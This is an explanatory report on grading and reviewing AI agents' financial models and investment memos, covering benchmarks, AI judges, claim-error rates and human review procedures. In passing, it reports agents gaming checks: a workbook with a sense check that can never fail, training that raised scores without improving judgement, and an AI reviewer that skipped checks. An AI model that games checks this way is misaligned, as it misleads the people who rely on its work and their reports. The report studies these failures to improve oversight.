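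### Grading professionals against one another

Lu and colleagues tested this idea on professionals. They took 137 valuation workbooks covering 65 companies, with two or three independently built models of each company. They treated one workbook as the answer key and graded another of the same company against it on up to nine quantities. A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the key, an implied share price within 10%, and a discount rate within half a percentage point. The score was the share of quantities that passed.

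Counting each direction separately, 108 pairs had at least three quantities to compare. Their median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of them scored below 0.70. The median rose to 0.50 when the tolerances were doubled, 0.67 when they were tripled, and 0.80 when they were quadrupled. A third of the pairs still scored below 0.70 with quadrupled tolerances, even though the resulting 40% tolerance on the share price would accept very different valuations.

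| Quantity | Meaning | Pairs that agreed | With triple tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | Return on safe government bonds | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | Forecast sales | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | Extra return investors require for holding shares | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | Share of profit paid in tax | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | How strongly the share price moves with the market | 27% | 67% |
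| Terminal growth | Growth rate after the forecast years | 27% | 47% |
| Implied share price | The model's value per share | 24% | 53% |
| WACC | The discount rate | 13% | 56% |

The weighted average cost of capital (WACC) averages the return shareholders require and the after-tax interest rate on debt, weighted by how much of the company's funding comes from equity and how much from debt.

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less on quantities that depend more on judgement and less on market data. The exact order depends on the tolerances, since WACC comes last in the third column but ahead of terminal growth and the share price in the fourth. Some of the disagreement may arise because analysts worked at different dates, which would help explain why a third of the pairs differed even on the risk-free rate. But the median was still 0.33 among models built from the same fiscal year's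 accounts, and none of the 14 share-price comparisons in that group agreed within 10%.

The median gap between two analysts covering the same company was 1.47 percentage points on the discount rate and 25% on the share price. In the simplified Tarn model, raising the rate from 9% to 10.47% lowers the value from $285.7 million to $236.1 million, or 17%. The study doesn't show which analyst was right, and some of the workbooks may have been poor or built for another purpose. But a client who grades an agent against one analyst's model will often penalise it for differences that a second professional's model would also have had.

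### Ranges drawn from professional practice

GAUGE replaces the single answer with a range of values that professionals use, drawn from 1,001 workbooks on 922 companies. For a discount rate, it first takes the rate in a professional's workbook for the same company, plus or minus 3.74 percentage points. In nine out of ten pairs of workbooks on the same company, the two rates differed by no more than that. GAUGE then builds a second range from the rates in all workbooks from the same industry, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth. The final range is the overlap between the two.

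Suppose a professional used a rate of 10.0% for Tarn, which gives a range of 6.26% to 13.74%, and the industry range is 7.5% to 11.5%. The two ranges overlap from 7.5% to 11.5%, and an agent whose rate falls in that range gets full credit. A rate that misses it by no more than half its width, so one as low as 5.5% or as high as 13.5%, gets partial credit. A rate further out, such as 14%, gets no credit.

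Giving full credit to any rate within a set range catches a rate of 0.9% or 19%, but it can't settle whether Tarn's rate should be 9% or 10%, because both are in the range. In the simplified model, rates in that range produce values from $210.5 million to $363.6 million.

GAUGE also relies on single workbooks more than its design suggests. It grades the forecast operating margin against one professional's figure and gives full credit for a forecast within 1.5 percentage points or 8% of it. For valuation multiples, such as the share price divided by earnings per share, it allows 20% either side of one workbook's multiples, although two professionals' share prices typically differed by 25%. Because it often lacked the data to apply these tests, it could grade the discount rate in only 801 of the 1,011 workbooks that agents completed, the multiples in 364 and the margin in 270.

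The program that applies the ranges checks only the numbers, so it gives no credit for a well-argued rate of 14% that falls outside the range, and full credit for a 9% that the agent entered without a reason. Someone reviewing a single model can avoid both mistakes by asking for the reasoning behind any rate and looking more closely at rates outside the range.

### How people and agents scored

Lu and colleagues had 55 people each do three of the tasks, with the same inputs and required files as the agents. The participants had no internet access but no time limit, and typically spent three to five hours on a model.

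| Group | Average score | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgement criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 agents | 53.4 | 93% | 78% |

The average counts a missing workbook as zero, while the pass rates cover only completed workbooks. All 24 agents passed a larger share of the mechanical criteria than of the judgement criteria, with a median gap of 26 points. The gap for senior analysts was 3.6 points, so the judgement criteria aren't simply harder for everyone. The agents were good at standard calculations and poor at adapting them to a company. They defined free cash flow consistently in 98% of cases, but they separated spending that maintains existing equipment from spending that adds capacity in only 2%.

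The average scores don't fit the published scoring rules. GAUGE gives 0, 60 or 100 points per criterion, and the 29 criteria checked by code can earn at most 60. A workbook with top marks on everything would therefore score about 79, or at most 85 if the most favourable set of criteria applied. Yet the senior analysts averaged 88.3, although the paper says that people and agents were scored identically. This makes the comparison between people and agents less reliable than it looks. The pass rates don't depend on the points, and Claude Fable 5 had a higher pass rate on judgement than the junior analysts, even though its average score was lower.

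Poeltl and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and also found that judgement remains a weak point. They looked for the cause of every wrong final answer. For the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of wrong answers occurred because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement. One agent, for example, repaid debt only from cash and left an agreed credit line unused.

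### When common practice is wrong

A range of acceptable assumptions based on what analysts usually do will include their common mistakes. Suppose most analysts in an industry assume that their companies will grow 5% a year forever, in an economy that grows 4%. An agent that makes the same assumption will fall within the range, even though the assumption implies that the company will eventually become larger than the economy.

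The validation of GAUGE partly answers this objection. For each company with several models, Lu and colleagues rebuilt the industry ranges without that company and checked whether its analysts' values fell inside. The ranges included 82.4% of the discount rates and 90.2% of the terminal growth rates. Very wide ranges would also do well on this test, so they made fake values by shifting the real ones up and down. The ranges excluded 29.0% of discount rates shifted by 1.47 points, the median gap between two analysts. They excluded 57.9% at twice that distance and 80.4% at three times.

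The ranges describe what professionals do and exclude many values they would not use, though a discount rate almost three points off still has about a 42% chance of passing. The higher scores of more experienced people are weaker evidence, because the participants came from the same commercial network as the workbooks. Senior analysts may score well partly because they work the way the people who built the workbooks do. None of these tests compares the professionals' forecasts with what the companies later earned, so they can't show that common practice is right. Lu and colleagues accept this limit, calling a value inside the range "defensible in the sense that professionals demonstrably use it", which they say is weaker than correct.

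### Rubrics and AI judges

Ranges only work for numbers. Benchmarks use a rubric to grade the reasoning behind a number, and they usually have an AI judge apply it because experts are slow and expensive.

A rubric works best when each criterion covers only one thing. "Is the Tarn revenue forecast well reasoned?" combines several questions, and two graders who weigh them differently could give different answers. Graders can more easily agree on whether the forecast separates Equipment and Service, whether each growth rate has a stated source, and whether the memo explains any departure from management's forecast.

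Some criteria need more than a yes or no. GAUGE has three levels for how an agent justifies its growth rates, shown here with invented examples for Tarn:

| Score | What the rubric requires | Tarn example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A flat or arbitrary rate with nothing outside the model to support it | 7% a year, with no reason |
| 1 | A link to at least one anchor, such as past growth, management's guidance or market size | 7% a year, because revenue grew 8.4% last year |
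| 2 | A forecast built from drivers that a reader can trace to the inputs | Service revenue built from the number of pumps under contract, the renewal rate and the price per contract |

The top score means that a reviewer can see which numbers the forecast depends on and dispute them one at a time, not that the forecast is right.

MBABench-2.0 uses one rubric for all its tasks. Of the rubric's criteria, 93 apply to every workbook, and each task's author decides in advance which of the other 36 apply. Poeltl and colleagues chose this design partly because it lets them test the judge on each criterion separately. A firm that writes a new rubric for every job has to rely on a judge that nobody has tested on those criteria.

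The judge also needs the right files. If it sees only a printed page, it can't tell a live formula from a typed number. The weak judge in the FinVerify tests rejected hundreds of correct answers when it didn't have the filings. GAUGE's judge receives the memo, the list of assumptions and the workbook with its formulas. It is told to give no credit for anything the memo claims but the workbook doesn't contain, and it has to name the cells behind each score so a person can look them up. But it receives at most 38,000 characters of the workbook, so it may not see all of a large model.

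An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same work. GAUGE runs its judge five times per criterion and takes the most common answer, or the lower score if there is a tie. In a small test on six workbooks, the estimated chance that a verdict would differ from the judge's usual one was 3.1% with a single vote, 2.2% with five and 1.6% with ten. Repeated grading removes some random variation, but not the mistakes the judge makes every time. To find those, someone has to compare its verdicts with known answers.

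### How often a judge is wrong

Poeltl and colleagues made this comparison in two ways. For each of the 109 criteria that their judge grades, they adapted a finished model into two examples, one clean and one with a planted violation. The judge, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, graded all 218 examples three times. Of its 654 verdicts, 98.2% were correct, with one false alarm and 11 missed violations.

They then had experts grade 12 workbooks built by agents. The judge matched the experts on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts. It missed 11.1% of the violations in these workbooks, compared with 3.4% of the planted ones, and raised false alarms on 1.82% of the criteria the workbooks satisfied. The planted violations were unambiguous by design, while real workbooks contain borderline cases and several faults at once. A firm that tests its judge only on planted errors will probably overestimate how many real ones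 it catches.

Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria and the Tarn workbook violates 10 of them. The judge would miss 10 × 0.111, or about 1.1 violations, and raise 90 × 0.0182, or about 1.6 false alarms. It would flag about 10.5 criteria in total, which is close to the true number, but about one flag in six would be wrong. If the error rates stay the same, the flags become less reliable as the work improves:

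| Criteria violated, out of 100 | Missed errors | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 50% |

The total score is therefore more trustworthy than the list of faults. If an agent automatically corrected everything the judge flagged in a nearly perfect workbook, about half its edits would change things that were already right.

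Most of the MBABench-2.0 criteria concern structure, formatting and formulas, so these rates may be too optimistic for questions of judgement. In an audit of GAUGE's judge, three experts labelled 460 verdicts. The judge agreed with their consensus 86.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 89.4% of the time. The judge's agreement was 91.2% on the most mechanical criteria it grades, 85.0% on assumptions and 82.9% on valuation. Lu and colleagues received only summary figures, so they couldn't examine individual disagreements. But the pattern is similar among professionals, who also agreed least on valuation.

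### Expert comparisons in GDPval

Experts can also compare deliverables without a rubric, as they did for OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), whose tasks include spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

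OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small, but both figures are low, since two people picking winners at random would agree half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and because of its limitations they don't provide automated grades for every task.

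Comparisons help a firm choose between two agents. They are less useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular memo, because the better of two memos can still be wrong. The graders may also have guessed who produced the work, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### Self-preference, length and polish

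An AI judge might favour work by its own model or by others from the same company. Two studies looked for this and found no clear sign of it. In MBABench-2.0, an agent running GPT-6 Astra scored 11.28 points higher than one running Claude Fable 5.1 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. Poeltl and colleagues regraded the same work with Fable 5.1 as the judge, and the Fable 5.1 agent still trailed the GPT-6 Astra agent by 11.58 points.

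GAUGE's judge is Claude Opus 4.8, and the two top-scoring agents also come from Anthropic. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol regrade 96 of the workbooks. It marked every agent lower, by an average of 5.2 points for Anthropic's models and 4.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It also ranked Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of itself. But these tests only compare one AI judge with another, so they would not reveal any preference both judges share for the way AI models write and lay out their work.

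The judges differed more in strictness. Fable 5.1 is a stronger and more expensive model than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored the same workbooks 1.91 points lower on average. A firm that switches judges should regrade some old work with the new judge. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter, the firm may think the agent has gotten worse.

There is less evidence on length. GAUGE instructs its judge to ignore effort, length and polish, but the validation doesn't test whether the judge does so. In GDPval, the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, inspect the layout as an image and avoid wordiness. Experts then preferred its work to the human version 5 percentage points more often. Since the prompt changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the shorter text contributed.

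Polish probably affects human graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude won more often overall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate was 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint files. These rates are consistent with graders rewarding appearance, but the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.

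A firm can test its own judge for these biases by adding a page of repetition to the Tarn memo, or improving the formatting without changing a word, and having the judge grade it again. The reasoning scores should stay the same. They should fall if the firm replaces the reason for the 7% growth rate with an irrelevant one.

### Agents trained on the grading material

Scores can also rise because an agent has learned what the grader checks for. GAUGE set aside 200 companies for training and tried two ways of teaching agents from them. Adding tables of typical assumptions for each industry to the prompt raised the valuation score by 4.0 points. The second method was to train a model on 146 examples of an agent's work, selected using the code-based checks. The model's valuation score rose by 8.4 points, but its assumptions score fell by 4.9, and its overall score hardly changed.

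In both experiments, most of the improvement was on criteria that compare numbers with professional practice. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned the usual ranges of professional numbers but not the judgement behind them. The training test covered only 15 tasks, and the researchers call it exploratory. Still, it suggests that a discount rate inside the usual range is weaker evidence about an agent's reasoning if the agent has seen the range.

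Agents can also meet a requirement in form only, even without being shown the rubric. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always lies in that range, so the check could never fail. A judge that only looks for the presence of sense checks would give credit for it. The criterion should require that the check can fail, which a reviewer can test by typing in an absurd forecast.

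The full MBABench-2.0 rubric and its model solutions are public, so future agents may train on them. Lu and colleagues are holding back about 600 workbooks for new tasks. A firm can likewise keep a few past deals out of every prompt and training set and use them only for testing.

### Questioning an assumption without an answer key

A reviewer can ask where an assumption in a model came from, how the agent derived it, how it compares with similar companies and what would have to be true for it to hold. The 7% growth rate and the 9% discount rate in the Tarn model show how much a reviewer can learn from these questions.

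The growth rate might come from a forecast by Tarn's management, an industry study or no source at all. GAUGE gives its top score for sourcing only if each key assumption has a precise pointer and a one-line reason. The reviewer should also consider who made the forecast. If Tarn's owners want to sell the company, they benefit from a high growth rate, so the forecast shows what management claims, not what is likely.

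The reviewer checks how the agent derived the discount rate by recalculating it from its parts. In one GAUGE workbook, for the manufacturer Emerson Electric, the agent assumed 85.4% equity at 9.75% and 14.6% debt at 3.6%, which gives the 8.85% it recorded. A suspiciously round rate is a reason to ask for this breakdown. Of the agents' discount rates, 40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% of those in professional workbooks.

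Rebuilding the discount rate also shows which input matters most. Suppose the agent used a risk-free rate of 4%, a beta of 1.2 and an equity risk premium of 5%, which gives Tarn a cost of equity of 4 + 1.2 × 5 = 10%. With 80% equity and 20% debt at 5% after tax, the discount rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9%. A beta of 1.45 would raise that rate to 10%. In the GAUGE data, two professionals' betas for the same company typically differed by 0.32, which would move Tarn's discount rate by about 1.3 percentage points. The reviewer should therefore ask how the agent chose the beta before checking the risk-free rate.

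A comparison with peers should include both their actual results and analysts' forecasts for them, because the forecasts can be too optimistic too. If five listed pump makers grew between 2% and 6% a year over the past five years, Tarn would have to outgrow all of them to reach 7%. That is possible, but the memo should give a reason specific to Tarn. The reviewer should choose the peers before seeing their growth rates, since an agent could otherwise pick the ones that make 7% look ordinary.

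A growth rate is easier to debate when reviewers ask what would have to be true for it to hold. At 7% a year, Tarn's revenue would rise from $412.0 million to $577.9 million by FY2030. Suppose its market is worth $4 billion today and grows 3% a year. Tarn's share would then have to rise from 10.3% to 12.5%, so the memo should explain which competitors would lose share and why, and whether Tarn's factories can make that many pumps.

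Agents seldom test a model this way unless someone asks. Only 9% of the agents' workbooks in GAUGE showed how the value changes with an operating driver such as price or volume. The Emerson workbook varied only the discount rate and terminal growth, and the judge gave it zero for that criterion in all five votes.

The same question applies to the recommendation. Suppose the owners want $260 million for Tarn. The simplified model values it at $285.7 million with a 9% discount rate, so the memo recommends buying. The value falls to $260 million at a rate of 20.0 / 260 + 0.02, or about 9.7%. The recommendation holds only if the right rate is below that, which leaves a margin of 0.7 points. This is about half the typical gap between two professionals' rates. The memo should state the break-even rate next to the recommendation, along with the agent's reasons for believing the true rate is lower.

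## Deciding what people should review and when to release the work

Every check described so far misses some errors, and few clients have time to redo everything the checks accept. So the client has to decide what people should read and when the Tarn memo can go to the investment committee. Both decisions depend on how many errors the whole memo is likely to contain.

### Why few wrong claims can mean many wrong memos

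Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, counted errors both per claim and per memo. Four agents each wrote a memo on each of 30 public companies for every quarter from 2023 to 2025, 1,440 in all. For each memo, the agent received the company's 10-Q or 10-K, its earnings release and sometimes a presentation or call transcript. It had to use only those documents to write 900 to 1,200 words and a table of key figures, without a valuation or a price target.

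A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and looked for evidence on each one in the same documents. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if evidence for the same company, period and measure directly contradicted it. It labelled claims it couldn't settle "unverified", and these did not count as errors. Depending on the agent, 1.17% to 1.77% of claims were refuted, but 36.94% to 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim.

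Even a low error rate per claim can leave many memos with at least one error. If each of a memo's n claims is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 claims and an error rate of 1%, that is 39.5%.

Luo and colleagues give the formula but don't use it for predictions, because errors may cluster. The "expected" column below comes from putting each agent's averages into the formula and is not in their paper.

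| Agent and model | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with an error, expected | Memos with an error, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen 3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

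The observed shares are lower because errors cluster, most of all in Codex's memos. Of Codex's 402 refuted claims, 132 were false statements that the company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on Home Depot, for example, Codex wrote in three sections that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release listed it as 0.8%. Without such claims, Codex's error rate would have been about 1.2%, close to the others'. Codex also wrote 25 memos with six or more refuted claims, while no other agent wrote more than one such memo. A reviewer who finds one error in a memo should therefore check the rest of it more closely.

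People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims to check the label and confirmed 188, or 94%. Most of the disagreements concerned the reporting period, the definition of the measure or evidence that fell short of a contradiction. Even if each mislabeled claim were the only refuted claim in its memo, the share of memos with an error would fall only from 39.7% to about 35%.

Errors that the program missed are a bigger uncertainty. Luo and colleagues also describe a review of 142 claims that the program had labelled "verified", but the paper has placeholders where the results should be. The program gave that label to 33,878 claims, so if 1% of them were wrong, that would add about 340 errors to the 1,063 refuted claims.

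The Home Depot memo contains an error of this kind that a reader can spot without checking a filing. It gives sales of building materials as $52.8 billion in a section on the latest quarter, but the company's total sales for that quarter were $39.7 billion. The figure evidently covers the full year. The program labelled the claim "partially verified", so it doesn't count as an error in the study.

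Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the error rate would have to fall a long way. For 95% of 50-claim memos to contain no errors, only about one claim in 1,000 could be wrong, assuming errors occur independently.

### What a sample can show

If one of a memo's 50 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks 10 at random has a 20% chance of finding the error. If three are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 50%. To have a 90% chance of finding the error when there is only one, the reviewer would have to check 45 claims.

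Sampling is more useful for judging an agent over many memos, but a clean sample doesn't rule out frequent errors. Suppose reviewers check 60 random claims from an agent's past work and find no errors. The true error rate could still be nearly 5%, because at that rate about one in 20 such samples would contain no errors. If 5% of claims were wrong, more than nine in ten memos of 50 claims would contain at least one error.

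*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on the time AI saves, gives a rule for how many claims to check. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q checks with no errors, which is 300 claims for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Because errors cluster within memos, ten claims from each of 30 memos are better evidence than 50 from each of six. The count should restart when the firm changes the model or the type of document.

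### Choosing what to check by materiality and risk

Auditors can't check every transaction either. Under the international standard ISA 320, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that people base on the accounts. The auditor sets a threshold for the accounts as a whole and plans the work around a lower one, because several small errors can be material when added together.

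A companion standard, ISA 530, covers sampling. An auditor can divide the items into groups, for example by value, and test more of the items in the groups that matter most. If the sample contains errors, the auditor has to investigate their cause and estimate how much error the untested items contain.

For the Tarn memo, an error is material if it could change the recommendation. The simplified model gives a value of $285.7 million, compared with the asking price of $260 million. That value drops to the asking price if next year's cash flow is 260 × (0.09 − 0.02) = $18.2 million instead of $20.0 million, so overstating the cash flow by $1.8 million is enough to make the recommendation wrong. The reviewer might follow up any error above half that amount, $0.9 million, in case there are others. A $1.8 million error in revenue from ten years ago would not change the recommendation. Some statements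 are material even without a dollar amount, such as a claim that nobody is suing Tarn.

The reviewer also has to consider how likely each kind of claim is to be wrong and how likely software is to notice. Together, these considerations suggest the following division of work:

| Part of the deliverable | What a person checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Figures that could reverse the recommendation | All of them | A missed error would be costly |
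| Claims on which software abstained | All of them | They have no verdict yet |
| "Not disclosed" claims and group totals | All of them | Agents often get them wrong |
| Other accepted claims | All in a short memo, a random sample in a large workbook | The software may have missed errors |
| Source documents | Lawsuits, debts and other items that the memo leaves out | An omission leaves no claim to check |

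The last row needs a person because software is especially bad at noticing omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created each of the remaining seven by deleting information from a paper.

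### How well people catch an AI's errors

Human reviewers can miss errors in the claims they are sent. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Large errors were easier to catch, but the experts still missed 45% of the ratings that were off by four points.

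At those rates, a reviewer checking a 50-claim memo with one error would probably miss the error and question roughly five correct claims. The experts also seldom changed their own ratings, even when they recognised a problem in the AI's.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

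The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts assessing tissue samples made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake of their own in another 29. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that estimating first reduced the effect. Still, the precaution takes little effort, and a reviewer of the Tarn memo could write down a plausible discount rate before looking at the agent's.

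There is less evidence from financial work. In a study of accountants by Choi and Xie, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants tended to step in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. That is a reason to send the cases where the AI abstains to senior people. Senior reviewers may become harder to find, because AI is taking over the entry-level work in which people learn to check, as the economist Christian Catalini argues in Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

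AI can also help people review work more accurately and quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. With an AI assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

### Citations, explanations and confidence signals

What reviewers see next to a claim affects how quickly they work and which errors they catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation from what they were told was a different AI.

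The last two columns are estimates, worked out from the published accuracy and the share of answers that each group accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

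Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a firm that measured only accuracy and speed might choose the explanations. But people who read them accepted 86.5% of the answers and missed most of the wrong ones. The researchers had told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, and more neutral explanations might do less harm. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people judged it more accurately with the full text than with an explanation. This suggests showing reviewers the passage behind each simple figure and the whole document for broader claims.

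Citations can reassure readers who never open them. Earlier studies described in *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface for checking claims, found that citations can raise trust even though some are inaccurate, and that highlighting uncertain text can reduce over-reliance.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of highlighting on 26 creative professionals. Their system underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how closely it matched the source. Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times, up from 3.5, and paid more attention to each yellow or red quotation than to each green one. The extra attention was justified, since 79 of the 84 yellow and red quotations were wrong.

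Trust in the system also rose, but participants did not open significantly more source documents, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the participants caught. A reviewer could easily think green meant that the source supported the claim, when it meant only that the words were in the source.

A good track record, like a green underline, can lead reviewers to check less, at least when the reviewer is an AI. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs with nine figures from company filings, and planted a wrong figure in 30% of them. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no errors through. When it was told that only 3% of briefs had an error, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the track record as unverified made little difference. In most of those briefs, it called the 3% figure unverified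 and then checked nothing.

The prompt also stated what each lookup and each missed error would cost, so the reviewer was partly following its instructions. People may behave differently. But the reviewer corrected every error whose line it looked up, so the problem was that it checked too few lines. Requiring a minimum set of lookups is safer than letting the reviewer, whether a person or a model, decide what to check.

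### How review time compares with the time saved

Luo and colleagues estimate that generating one memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and 4 cents with Qwen. Most of the cost of using an agent comes from the time people spend on its output.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives a rough idea of how much time that is. Lijo takes the following averages from it: an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task, GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a draft, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review one. Experts preferred GPT-5's draft to the human version 39% of the time. If they redo every other task from scratch, the average time is:

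4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves only 44 minutes, or 11%. If repairing a failed draft takes half as long as redoing it, the average falls to about 237 minutes. If repairs take no time, it falls to 113.5 minutes, so the process can be at most about 3.6 times as fast while people review everything at this pace. The review time comes from experts who were grading drafts, and a reviewer at a firm might work faster or slower.

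A direct measurement falls between these cases. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared recorded times for 220 GDPval tasks and found that experts who used AI spent about 23% less time on average, counting the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

AI can also save time but make work less accurate. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made an average of 0.245 more errors, so AI was worth using only if fixing an error took less than 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes.

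The same reasoning shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it and c minutes if it gets out. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ and then saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays if:

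q > κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so drafts are worth checking if more than 0.85% of them contain an error. In the memo study, about 40% did. The formula assumes at most one important error per draft, and nobody has tested it on people.

Putting the source passage next to each claim can reduce the time reviewers spend per error caught. Suppose a 50-claim memo contains 0.6 errors on average and the reviewer catches half of them. If each claim takes three minutes to look up, the reviewer spends 500 minutes for every error caught. With the source passage beside the claim, a check might take one minute, which would reduce the total to about 167 minutes per error. Either is a small amount of time for a $260 million purchase, but the difference could determine whether anybody checks a routine quarterly memo.

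### A release procedure

According to Luo and colleagues, Anthropic's published reference agents for financial work rely on a person to approve every document and have no systematic check of each claim against its source. Luo and colleagues propose a loop in which a program verifies each claim, the agent revises the claims that fail, and the program checks them again before release. They haven't tested whether this reduces errors. The procedure below adds people to that loop and is also untested as a whole.

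1. Run the gates first. If the balance sheet doesn't balance, a required file is missing or the source bundle has changed, return the work before anyone spends time reading it.
2. Check every claim, and send the rejected ones back to the agent with the evidence. A person should look at the rejections first, because some will be false alarms. After two failed revisions, a person takes over the claim.
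3. Send abstentions and material figures to people, with the source passages attached. The agent must not delete a claim or reword it vaguely just to get rid of an abstention.
4. Have someone other than the requester do the review. The person who ordered the memo may want the deal to go ahead or have a deadline to meet. The reviewer needs the authority to block the release, since an objection that changes nothing is useless.
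5. Log each verdict with its evidence, the reviewer's name, the time and the version of the file.
6. After every revision, run all the checks again on all the files. An approval covers only the version that the reviewer saw, which its hash identifies.

A firm can measure how well step 3 works by planting a few errors in a copy of an old memo and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Suppose the first version of the Tarn workbook fails a gate because its closing cash doesn't match the balance sheet. The agent fixes this, and the second version passes. The memo contains 50 claims, of which software accepts 38, rejects 3 and abstains on 9. An analyst who isn't working on the deal reviews them. With the source passages attached, the 38 accepted claims take about a minute each. The analyst's log includes these entries:

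| Claim | Software's verdict | What the analyst found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 revenue was $412.0 million | Accept | The 10-K agrees | None |
| Service was 39.5% of FY2025 revenue | Reject | The agent divided by FY2024 revenue | The agent corrects it to 36.4% |
| Operating costs were $362.6 million | Reject | A false alarm: the filing prints costs as negative numbers | The claim stays, and the firm fixes the rule |
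| Cash flow will be $20.0 million next year | Abstain | The forecast leaves out $1.4 million for customers who pay late | The agent corrects the workbook |
| The largest service contract keeps its current prices | Abstain, because the contract is missing | The contract, once Tarn supplies it, contains a discount worth $0.5 million a year | The agent corrects the workbook and the memo |

Neither correction to the cash flow would reverse the recommendation alone. The late payments reduce the value to $265.7 million and the discount reduces it to $278.6 million, both above the asking price. Together they lower the cash flow to $18.1 million and the value to 18.1 / 0.07 = $258.6 million, so these assumptions no longer support the memo's recommendation to buy Tarn for $260 million.

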